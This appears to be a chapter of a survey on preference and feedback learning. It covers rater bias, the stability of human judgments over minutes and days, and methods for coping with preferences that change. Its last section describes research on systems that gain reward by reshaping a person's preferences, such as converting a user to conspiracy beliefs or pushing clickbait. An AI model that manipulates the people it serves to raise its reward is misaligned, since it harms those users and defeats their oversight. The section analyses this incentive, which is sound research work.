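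The weights in the Preference Transformer rise sharply at certain moments, such as when the maze robot turns towards the goal or flips over. This is consistent with attention to peaks, but flipping over usually ruins the rest of the run, so a sensible judge would also give it a lot of weight. The learning program may also add its own bias. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) describes how some deep reinforcement learning programs overweight peaks, with no human rater involved, because of how they spread credit over past steps.

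A newer model uses the idea of a peak to explain when people step in. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), Wang and Fitzgerald analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements. They considered two accounts of how the robot's behaviour changes before a correction. Either it gets steadily worse until the person intervenes, or it improves up to a hidden peak and then gets worse, in which case the program has to estimate where the peak was.

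Either account can be used to infer, from a single correction, which of two earlier moments the person liked better. These extra comparisons helped predict when people would intervene, but comparing the corrected path with the robot's original plan was more useful for inferring the goal. In both accounts, the value of a moment depends only on the robot's state and the goal, so a peak is a high point in what the robot did. The model doesn't assume that people remember peaks out of proportion.

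### What the rater thinks the learner can do

The regret model assumes that raters imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends. A rater who doubts the learner may reasonably choose differently. The dog's short clean route has a return of 6, and the detour has a return of 4. Suppose the short route passes green cells for three steps, and the trainer thinks the dog has a 20% chance of slipping onto a green cell at each step. A slip scores 4 points less than an ordinary step, so the expected return of the short route falls by 3 × 0.2 × 4 = 2.4, to 3.6. This is less than the detour's 4, so a trainer who expects slips should prefer the detour.

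*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that replaces perfect behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour the rater expects from the learner. If the rater expects the learner to keep behaving as it does now, each step's score becomes the advantage that COACH uses. The rater could then judge the same pair of clips differently as the learner improves.

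To test whether such beliefs matter, they recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car obey the rules and overtake safely. Another saw it drift across lanes and crash. A third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip but left less room for error.

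Each group had 46 people after attention checks and random removals to make the groups the same size. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, so we can't tell whether the crash lowered people's confidence, the safe drive raised it, or both. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

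The people who saw the crash also wrote more critical comments about the car's abilities. This supports the researchers' explanation over the possibility that watching a crash makes people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they believe about this car.

In a separate simulation with computer-generated labels, a learner had to reach a goal near a cliff while some of its actions were random. Labels based on perfect control led it to walk too close to the edge. When half its actions were random, its average return was −8.45 with those labels and −7.36 with labels based on the correct amount of randomness. Labels based on the correct amount usually gave the best result, but with 10% randomness, labels based on perfect control did better, at 3.11 compared with 1.47.

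### When a program stands in for people

Because human labels are expensive, researchers usually test their methods with a program that picks the clip with the higher summed reward. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) checks this practice on three tasks in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to stand, walk or run.

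Fifty people judged every pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Feedback arrived in ten rounds, one every 20,000 training steps, and training continued after the last round at step 190,000. A second set of learners got labels from the program. Both sets fitted a standard summed-reward model, which matched the program's labels exactly but did not necessarily match the labels people gave.

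The researchers measured performance as a share of what a learner achieved with the task's own reward. They also ran a separate test of the first round alone, in which people and the program labelled the same clips:

| Task | First round only: people / program | Up to the last round: people / program | After the last round: people / program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
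| Walk | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The simple rule was good enough for most of the time the learners were receiving feedback. People's labels trained the figure about as well as labels from a program that followed the rule perfectly. In the first round, people and the program gave the same label for running only 58% of the time, yet the resulting learners performed almost equally well.

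People had an advantage in that first round, when the figure was mostly flailing. They often called a pair a tie, while the program always picked a winner, however tiny the difference. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties helped, since a meaningless preference can mislead the reward model.

After the last round, the learners trained by the program moved ahead, especially at standing. The researchers suggest that once both clips look nearly right, people can no longer see which is better, while a program can still calculate it. Random disagreement among raters doesn't seem to be the main problem, because agreement rose from poor to moderate during training. Agreement also wasn't a good guide to which labels to use. When learners were trained on the first-round pairs with the most agreement, they did worse at standing and walking than when trained on a random selection, and about the same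 at running.

The late gap may also overstate how badly people did. The researchers scored every learner with the same reward formula that the program had used to label the clips, so a figure that moved in a way people liked but the formula didn't reward would have scored lower.

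## Do people keep the same standards over minutes and days?

Whether a trainer's standard stays the same is hard to check during live training, because a learner that keeps improving seldom does exactly the same thing twice. To study change over a few minutes, researchers have to find moments when the learner's behavior was closely similar and compare the feedback. Change over days is easier to study, because they can ask someone the same question again and see whether the answer changes.

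### Similar clips, different scores

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, asked 50 adults with no experience of the tasks to train a program to play three games. In Bowling, the program chooses where to release the ball and how to steer it. In Find Treasure, it searches a maze it can only partly see, and in Hide and Seek, it chases an opponent through a maze. The trainers scored the program continuously from −1 to 1 by moving a mouse pointer over a window. The program shifted each score back by one or two seconds, depending on the game, to allow for the trainer's delay.

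The program adds these scores to the game's own reward, and a neural network learns to predict them so that it can replace the trainer later. The network is trained as if feedback follows a fixed function H(s, a), as in TAMER, although the GUIDE paper notes that people's criteria often change during training. The method still raised the success rate in the maze games by up to 30% compared with the same learning algorithm without a trainer.

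Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, thought that trainers' changing criteria were limiting the network's performance. They hypothesised that trainers first reward a program for trying things out and later expect it to head for the goal, so they praise behaviour early on that they later criticise. They checked for this in the recorded scores, which cover five minutes of Bowling and ten minutes of each maze game per person.

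Each score belongs to a clip of three consecutive images. An image-recognition network turned every clip into a list of numbers, and a technique called t-SNE placed the clips on a flat map, with similar clips close together. Ji and Chen then coloured each clip by its score. For most trainers, high- and low-scoring clips were mixed on the map, though less obviously in Bowling. For one trainer, they also picked eight clips from each game and matched each with the nearest clip on the map that was at least 100 time steps earlier or later. The matched clips looked almost identical but had very different scores.

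This shows that scores are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that they drift. Suppose two trainers each score four near-identical clips:

| | Minute 1 | Minute 3 | Minute 7 | Minute 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer who gets stricter | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Erratic trainer | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Both trainers gave the same four scores in different orders, but their maps would show the same four colours because the maps don't include time. The matched clips were far apart in time, but we can't tell whether the delay contributed to the difference without comparing similar clips from a few seconds apart.

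What the program did earlier could also explain the mixture. Going down a corridor for the first time is exploration, but going down it again a moment later wastes time, so a trainer with a fixed standard should score the two differently. The maze games do display the area the program has already explored, but a general-purpose image network may treat two views as similar if they differ in little besides that display. The delay correction may also contribute. The GUIDE researchers chose it after trying the tasks themselves and used the same correction for every trainer, so a slower trainer's scores could be matched to the wrong clips.

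A better test would compare many pairs of similar clips and check whether their scores differ more when the clips are further apart in time. If trainers are only erratic, scores given five seconds apart should differ as much as scores given five minutes apart. A difference that grows with time would mean something has changed, but that could be the learner's skill rather than the trainer's standard.

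### Comparing only nearby clips

Ji and Chen address this by comparing only scores given close together in a session. Their program takes a window of ten consecutive clips, which covers about five seconds, and compares the scores of every pair, making 45 comparisons. If one clip's score is higher by at least 0.1, which is 5% of the full range, the program records that the trainer preferred that clip. Otherwise it records a tie. The window then moves along by one clip. A ten-minute session has about 1,200 clips and yields more than 10,000 different pairs. The program uses these pairs to train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula.

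Suppose a trainer gives exploring 0.5 and standing still 0.1 in the second minute, but has become stricter by the eighth minute and gives them 0.1 and −0.3. Exploring scores 0.4 higher than standing still in both minutes. But if the program mostly stood still early on and mostly explored later, many of the scores for both will be 0.1, and a network trained to predict raw scores will learn that they are about equally good.

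This also works for the kind of drift that Ji and Chen describe, as long as the trainer's ranking stays the same. In early comparisons the trainer prefers wandering to standing still, in later ones the trainer prefers heading for the treasure to wandering, and a single reward function can fit both. But if a trainer first prefers caution to speed and later reverses that preference, the early and late comparisons will contradict each other, and short windows won't help.

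A second version of the method adds voting. Each of the 50 trainers' reward models compares every pair of clips, and the label is the share of votes for the first clip, with a tie counting as half a vote. If 35 models vote for the first clip, 10 for the second and 5 for a tie, the label is (35 + 2.5) / 50 = 0.75. A final reward model learns from these labels.

Both versions took over after the trainers left, and learning continued for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. Ji and Chen first looked at the 15 trainers who scored best on a set of cognitive tests. For this group, the version without voting beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. The voting version did best in every game with either group. In the two maze games, it also beat a detailed reward written by experts.

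These gains are weak evidence of drift, because the new method changes more than the time between the scores it compares. It also learns from comparisons instead of predicting numbers, gets many training examples from each score and ignores small differences. Any of these changes could help with a trainer who is noisy but never drifts. The improvement in Bowling also suggests that the gains may not come from correcting drift, since similar clips showed the least obvious inconsistency in that game. Voting mainly removes errors that differ from one trainer to another, and it couldn't remove a drift that all 50 trainers shared.

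In a more informative experiment, Ji and Chen kept the comparisons but drew the pairs from the whole session instead of from short windows, and the program did worse. Scores given close together in time are therefore easier to compare than scores given far apart. But an attempt at either maze lasts at most 15 seconds, so two clips from the same five seconds usually come from the same attempt. They share the maze, much of the history, the learner's skill level and the trainer's frame of mind. The result therefore fits drift, policy-dependence and dependence on history about equally well.

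### The same patients, days later

Repeating the same question avoids most of these problems, because the item stays the same and there is no learner to improve. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this with a moral choice in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asking which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients' descriptions covered eight features, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes.

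Each session had 60 such pairs and took about 22 minutes. Participants could do up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. Two of the six were easy. In one, patient A would gain five more years of life, but the other seven features all favoured patient B. Two were harder, with two features favouring each patient, and the last two were harder still, with four features favouring each.

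Of 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of them completed all five. The results cover only the 404, who may well be more careful than the people who dropped out or failed the attention checks.

Keswani and colleagues measure response stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match that person's most common answer. Someone who sees a pair six times and picks A, A, B, A, A, A has a stability of 5/6, or 83%. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often on harder pairs.

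These figures make people look more consistent than they are, for two reasons. First, the lowest possible stability is 50%, but a person who answered by tossing a coin six times would score about 66% on average, because the measure counts whichever answer came up more often. Second, two answers to the same question differ more often than the figures suggest. If someone picks A 80% of the time, two separate answers will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Most developers ask each question only once, so they rely on a single one of these answers.

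Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. A smaller study with a similar design, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), asked people the same kind of question in ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis included 19 people in the first part of the study and 52 in the second. In the second part, a pop-up asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer on a controversial pair. On one pair, these departures took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

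The rates of change were similar to those in the larger study. People departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and 10% to 14% of the time on the four pairs that divided people. In the second part, 47 of the 52 people changed at least one answer.

### Does a changed answer mean a changed standard?

Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when a pair was a close call by their own standards, when they weighed many features, and when they took longer to decide. The researchers conclude that the changes are more than random noise. But a fixed standard with ordinary random error would also produce more changes on close calls. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses the higher-scoring patient 88% of the time when the scores differ by 2 points, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5, even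 if the scores never change. Changed answers alone therefore don't rule out time-consistent feedback.

If people contradicted themselves as often on repeats within a session, at most 22 minutes apart, as on repeats across several days, noise would be a simpler explanation than changing standards. Response stability pools the two kinds of repeat, so it can't show whether they did.

Model stability gets closer to the question, because it compares whole patterns of choice. The researchers fit a simple statistical model to a person's 60 answers from one session and another to the answers from a later session. Both models then predict that person's choice for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The measure is the agreement between them, corrected for chance:

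model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If the two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Identical predictions give 1, and agreement at the chance rate gives 0.

Agreement between the models fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the link is weak (Spearman correlation −0.12, p < 0.001). The paper's text describes the correlation as positive, but the coefficient is negative, and the researchers conclude, consistent with the figure's caption, that agreement falls with time. The squared correlation is about 0.014, so the length of the gap accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in the rankings. People who completed more sessions also contributed most of the long gaps. Practice increases with time too, since someone starting a fifth session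 has already made 240 of these choices. People may therefore have changed because they were getting used to the task.

A fall in agreement as the gap between sessions gets longer is better evidence of drift than changed answers alone, because random error at a constant rate wouldn't cause that fall.

The overall level of agreement is harder to interpret. Sixty answers are few for fitting a model, so two sessions can produce different models even if the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much this matters by simulating a chooser who applies one rule without ever making a mistake. They fitted models to each session's answers and compared the predictions, without correcting for chance:

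| Models compared | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the simulated chooser | 88% | 89% |
| Two sessions of the same person | 81% | 80% |
| Two different people | 75% | 73% |

Real people disagreed with themselves on about 20% of pairs, but a perfectly consistent simulated chooser would show more than half as much disagreement. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference as evidence that people change how they decide. However, a person with a fixed rule who sometimes makes mistakes would also be less consistent than the simulated chooser. It would be fairer to add random errors to the simulation, at the rate people showed on the repeated pairs, and then see whether any difference was left.

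People agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but the comparison is uneven. The models used to compare different people were based on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves were based on one session each and were therefore noisier.

### Four patterns of change

Keswani and colleagues then divided their 404 participants at the median of each measure:

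| Answers to repeated pairs | Model from session to session | People | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed down in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and changed their weights a great deal |

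Splitting at the median labels about half the people "unstable" whatever their actual level, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. The measure of changing weights is a running total that can only rise from one session to the next, so its rise in the last group isn't evidence of drift by itself. But that group does stand out, because its total is higher than the others'.

The people who narrowed down to fewer features may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out over several hundred choices what mattered to them. Their choices look the same in both cases, so it is difficult to say which changes a learner should follow. Asking people how they decided may not settle the question either, because participants with stable answers tended to name more features than their choices showed them using, though this difference between the groups was only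 just significant.

### What instability costs a learner

The researchers trained three kinds of program to predict people's choices. Two were neural networks that learned from one person at a time, and the third was GPT-2, an early language model, which learned from everyone's answers together. A network based on the Bradley–Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. GPT-2 had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors than the other two programs in every group.

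Most of this gap could arise without drift, because erratic people are hard to predict on any day, and the unseen answers used to test each program weren't necessarily later ones. To look for drift, the researchers trained a network on a single session and measured its errors in later sessions. For the least stable group, errors rose with the number of questions since training when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session. When it was trained on the second, the rise was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

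The paper's regression for networks trained on the first session implies that the error rate rises over the next 240 questions by about 4 percentage points for the least stable people and about 2 for the most stable. The two groups already differ by about 10 points at the start. For a learner trained on these choices, the initial difficulty of predicting inconsistent people is therefore a bigger problem than the change over the following week or so.

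The participants were members of the public with no stake in the outcome, and nobody followed them for more than a couple of weeks. Doctors who make such decisions regularly might be more consistent, and people's views might change more over months.

### Do people who rate chatbots agree with themselves?

Very few studies, all small, have asked people who judge language models to rate the same replies again. The clearest figures come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

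People preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called the reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few answers, this difference could easily be chance, but it fits the finding that people change their minds more often when the choice is close. Some of the other 24 cases may not be reversals, because people could answer "about the same" the second time.

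The chatbot users were roughly as consistent as the kidney participants were on the hardest pairs. Their 68% agreement looks much lower than the kidney results because the measures are different. If a person picks one option 80% of the time, two of their answers will agree 68% of the time.

The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" answer. That gives cleaner data but leaves out the close calls. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls give a learner the most information about where a person draws the line, but are also the least reliable.

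*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports steadier ratings. Annotators rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Out of 24 repeats, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. The average change was at most a third of a point. But similarity is less subjective than preference, so these ratings may overstate how consistent people are about which reply they like.

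Existing datasets sometimes contain accidental repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. They found 683 pairs of ratings, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Only 44 of the 136 involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model. We can't use these 44 to estimate how often people contradict themselves on identical items, because the researchers selected them for their large differences.

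Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases, including a simple exchange of greetings, gave raters nothing to have a real preference about. In another 14, they thought a person could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers based these labels on their own reading of the content and didn't ask the raters. If the labels are right, much of the inconsistency comes from people who had no settled standard that could drift.

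Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for "choice blindness" by having people compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapping some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, so they may not have held their original preferences very firmly.

Wu also corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the models' accuracy on standard comparisons, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the damage.

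Dropping inconsistent raters can make the majority verdicts stricter. In a second dataset, where people scored how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Whether a reward model trained on the stricter verdicts would be better is an open question.

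### Weeks of ordinary use

Outside experiments, people rarely see the same reply twice, so a change in their ratings can have several causes. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of a chatbot designed to respond to users' emotions, the average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. One participant said she couldn't tell whether the system had improved or she had become better at using it. Another increasingly wanted practical suggestions, which looks like a real change in standards. A third started sharing less after getting repetitive advice. Some of Cobot's users may have lost interest in its roll calls in a similar way.

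Randomised trials can at least show whether the chatbot causes a change. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran trials with 3,534 people, using models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking models, people's enjoyment of the conversations and their desire to continue them diverged. Measuring approval by return visits could therefore show a different trend from asking the same people for ratings.

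## Can a learner keep up with feedback that changes?

A trainer may praise the dog for the detour on Monday and scold it for the same detour on Friday, so the program has to decide how much Monday's ratings still count. The usual remedies are to give recent feedback more weight and to keep asking for new feedback. Both assume that a person's latest feedback is the best guide to what they want. That is reasonable if the trainer has reconsidered the detour, but not if the trainer is tired or the program has changed the trainer's mind.

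### Trusting recent feedback more

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training language models on comparisons. DPO doesn't fit a separate reward model. It scores a reply by how much more probable the model has become to write it:

score = τ × log(probability now / probability before training),

where τ is a constant. DPO puts the difference between two replies' scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model to make people's choices more probable. A comparison from last year counts as much as one from yesterday.

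The new version, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each comparison's contribution by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the current time step and t is the time step of the comparison. Here γ discounts older comparisons, not future rewards as it does in a return. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the latest time step counts in full, and one from 50 steps earlier counts for about 8% as much. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary DPO. Non-stationary DPO requires a date for every comparison but no theory of how preferences change.

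The choice of γ is a trade-off between stale data and too little data. Suppose a trainer has rated the same step 100 times. The first 75 ratings averaged +20, but then the trainer became stricter, and the last 25 averaged −10. Single ratings vary by about 20 points either way. The program wants to know the current standard, −10, and takes a discounted average:

| γ | Average estimate | Typical error | Typical error if the standard had always been −10 |
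|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 22.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 19.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | −7.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

With γ = 0.99, the program still rates the step as good. With γ = 0.5, its estimate is right on average but only as precise as the average of three ratings. The best of the four values is 0.9 only because the standard changed. If it hadn't, a plain average would have been more than twice as accurate.

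Son and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that drift can do. They measure how much less reward the trained model earns, by the person's current standard, than the ideal model would. Apart from constants and logarithms, this shortfall is at most

d × √B / n^(1/4),

where d is the number of features the model uses to score replies, n is the number of comparisons, and B is the total distance that the ideal settings moved while people were giving feedback. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas four times as many would be enough under standard guarantees for a reward that never changes.

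This assumes that B stays the same as the dataset grows. If a person keeps changing at a steady rate, B grows along with n, and the limit gets worse as the dataset covers a longer period. The guarantee therefore suits only people whose total change is limited. The designer must also know an upper bound on B in advance to choose γ, and have comparisons from every time step.

All the drift in the experiments was simulated. One experiment used survey answers about global issues, gradually replacing American opinions with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones over 100 time steps. A language model trained with non-stationary DPO predicted the final opinions with over 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing. Simply adding the time step to the model's prompt made little difference.

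In other experiments, the labels switched suddenly from one automatic judge to another. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the new method's lead grew to as much as 20 points. But in one of these experiments, the researchers calculated γ from when the switch happened. Their formula gives about 0.77 for a switch at step 80 of 100. A developer with real ratings wouldn't know whether or when people had changed their minds.

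However, a rough guess at γ may be good enough. In a small artificial task, any value from 0.5 to 0.97 gave more than 80% accuracy. Discarding old data completely was more sensitive to the choice of window length, because a long window let in contradictory comparisons and a short one slowed learning.

Non-stationary DPO also matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift. That test used 10,000 comparisons, which at γ = 0.95 were worth about 3,850 equally weighted ones. A dog trainer's 300 ratings, discounted the same way, would be worth about 115, so unnecessary discounting would hurt more there. Discounting can also discard old comparisons that are still right. Pref-GUIDE's short windows keep them, as long as the person's ranking hasn't changed.

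Another drawback of faster adaptation is that the learner's target moves more often. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

### Asking again after acting

Discounting helps only if new feedback keeps arriving. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that keeps written notes on each user's preferences. The assistant asks before acting if the notes don't cover a request, and the user can correct any mistakes afterwards.

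Suppose the notes list Coke as a user's favourite drink, but the user now prefers Sprite. When the user asks for "my favourite drink", the assistant finds an answer in the notes, so it doesn't check which drink the user means. It will bring Coke every time unless it can learn from the user's reaction.

Liang and colleagues prove that if the assistant is confident in its notes and ignores feedback after its actions, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of requests. If it corrects its notes after the first mistake, it makes at most one mistake for each change in preference, however many requests there are.

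Their proof uses a case with two actions. Suppose there are 100 requests, and the user switches from Coke to Sprite at one of them, with every request equally likely. By request t, the user has switched with probability t/100. Bringing Coke is therefore wrong with probability t/100, and bringing Sprite is wrong with probability (100 − t)/100. Without feedback, the assistant can't do better than take the smaller risk each time, which means bringing Coke for the first half and Sprite for the second. Its expected number of mistakes is

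(sum over t of min(t, 100 − t)) / 100 = 2,500 / 100 = 25.

An assistant that always brings Coke makes about 50 mistakes on average. With 1,000 requests, even the best schedule leads to 250 mistakes. With feedback, the assistant brings the wrong drink once, corrects its notes and makes no more mistakes, whether there are 100 requests or 1,000.

The proof doesn't quite show that feedback has to come after the action. It assumes that the assistant never has a reason to ask in advance, but halfway through this example even the best guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. An assistant that allowed for changing tastes could ask "Is it still Coke?" before every tenth request. It would ask ten questions and make 4.5 mistakes on average. Correcting the assistant afterwards is less trouble for drinks, but asking in advance makes more sense when a single mistake would be serious.

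The proof also assumes that the user corrects every mistake. If the user corrects only one mistake in five, the assistant makes five mistakes on average after each change, but this average still doesn't grow with the number of requests.

Liang and colleagues tested four versions of the assistant on simulated users. Forty of these users asked a robot to fetch or put away things at home or in an office, and 20 others asked for help with online shopping. Each assistant first learned one set of preferences. The researchers then changed the preferences, sometimes to the exact opposite, and let the assistant learn again. A user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy might now want an energy drink. After each round of learning, they tested the assistant without any feedback:

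| Assistant | Robot: before / after the change | Shopping: before / after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32% / 45% | 28% / 27% |
| Asks before acting | 54% / 36% | 34% / 56% |
| Learns from corrections | 68% / 68% | 39% / 67% |
| Does both | 71% / 69% | 41% / 70% |

In the robot task, the assistant that only asked in advance did worse after the change than an assistant with no memory. Its notes were out of date but written with confidence, so it rarely asked. In the shopping task, the same assistant improved after the change, though it still did worse than the assistants that learned from corrections. Every shopping assistant with a memory did much better on the second set of preferences, so the second set may have been easier to learn.

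Most of the benefit came from corrections. Adding questions in advance improved the final scores little, but it prevented many early mistakes while the assistant was still learning a user's preferences. Real users would probably be less helpful than the simulated ones. When the shopping assistant made a bad purchase, for example, a program identified exactly which feature the shopper disliked.

### Has the person changed their mind?

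An assistant that rewrites its notes after every complaint will also act on mistaken complaints. Suppose a user who always prefers Coke complains about it by mistake at 5 of 100 requests. The assistant brings Sprite after each complaint and then has to change back, so it brings the wrong drink five times. An assistant that followed the user's most common answer would never bring the wrong drink. But if the user's preference changed to Sprite after 50 requests, that assistant would keep bringing Coke for about the next 50. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant has no way of dealing with mistaken feedback.

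Keswani and colleagues draw the same distinction from their study of kidney allocation. Giving recent choices more weight suits a real change of mind, while methods designed for noisy labels suit random inconsistency. They argue that a designer can't tell from choices alone which method to use, because the choices don't show why the person chose differently.

A program can detect from feedback that something has changed if it has enough feedback and a record of its order. Suppose a trainer praises a step ten times and scolds it ten times. If the order were random, all ten praises would come before all ten scoldings only about once in 185,000 cases. With two praises and two scoldings, the same pattern would turn up one time in six. So a program can often tell drift from random error after many repetitions of the same step, but rarely after a few.

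Someone's choices alone, however many there are, aren't enough to tell whether the program should follow a change in them. Keswani and colleagues think the program should follow someone who came to rely on fewer features after working out what mattered, but not someone who did so because they were tired. Someone whose views are still unformed should see more cases before the program settles on anything. A program might better serve someone who deliberately weighs many features by following their current choices and pointing out where they contradict themselves.

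One proposal is to ask people for their reasons. A learner should respond differently to "I was in a hurry" than to "I hadn't thought about the waiting list," even if the choices are identical. People's explanations aren't perfect evidence, but a learner can at least use them to distinguish cases that look the same in the data.

### Helping someone who is still learning

A person may also have fixed preferences but still be discovering them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone trying out different ways to organise a desk. A robot that assumes people already know what they like will mistake these early experiments for settled preferences.

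They model this as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options ("arms") without knowing how good each one is on average. In their version, the person asks for an option, and the robot either carries out the request or chooses another option. The person then experiences the result, but the robot sees only what they ask for next, not how much they enjoyed it.

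If the person already knows the best option and only makes random errors, the robot can choose whatever they have asked for most often. If someone asks for the better of two desk layouts 60% of the time and the worse one 40%, the robot's expected total loss is at most about 50 times the loss from one wrong choice, no matter how long it helps.

The same robot can fail permanently with a person who is learning. Suppose the old layout is always worth 5 points a day, and a new one is worth 9 on good days and 3 on bad days, which are equally likely. The new layout is better on average, at 6 points a day. But if the person tries it once on a bad day, they may ask for the old layout from then on. The robot counts their requests and settles on the old layout, so the person gets an average of one point a day less than they could. Neither of them will discover the mistake. Giving less weight to earlier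 requests wouldn't help, because all the recent ones are for the old layout.

Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this trap if the person asks most often for the option that has been best in their experience so far. The robot occasionally tries every option, including ones the person has given up on, so the person sometimes has to put up with a layout they didn't ask for. It does this less and less often, and otherwise chooses the most requested option. As the person gets a fairer impression of each option, their requests become a reliable guide, and the average loss falls towards zero.

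More surprisingly, people who learn badly on their own can be easy to help. For example, someone who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure will, when acting alone, keep abandoning good options after bad luck. But a robot that knows this habit can infer from each request whether the last attempt succeeded, so it can do as well as the best possible player who sees every result directly.

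This approach replaces the assumption of a fixed standard with an assumption about how people learn, which has to be roughly right for the person the robot is helping. It also assumes that the underlying value of each option stays the same, so it doesn't cover a person whose taste in desks really changes.

### When the learner changes the person

COACH allows ratings to change as the learner improves, but requires the trainer's goal to stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the system can change that goal.

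One extension of the MDP gives the reward a parameter θ, which stands for everything about the person that affects their judgment, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change θ as well as the state, so the person's current and future selves can assign different rewards to the same action.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, showing him a conspiracy theory at every step totals −100 over one step, 0 over two, +100 over three and +800 over ten. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. By Bob's original standard, the same ten steps total −1,000.

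The problem also arises with other numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove that a system able to permanently change a person in a way that raises the average reward per step will have an incentive to do so if it plans far enough ahead. If the change first loses 500 points and then earns one extra point per step, the extra points make up for the loss after 500 steps.

Planning less far ahead doesn't remove the problem, because some forms of influence are rewarded immediately. A recommender system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, even though users come to distrust its recommendations. A system that planned further ahead could take this loss of trust into account.

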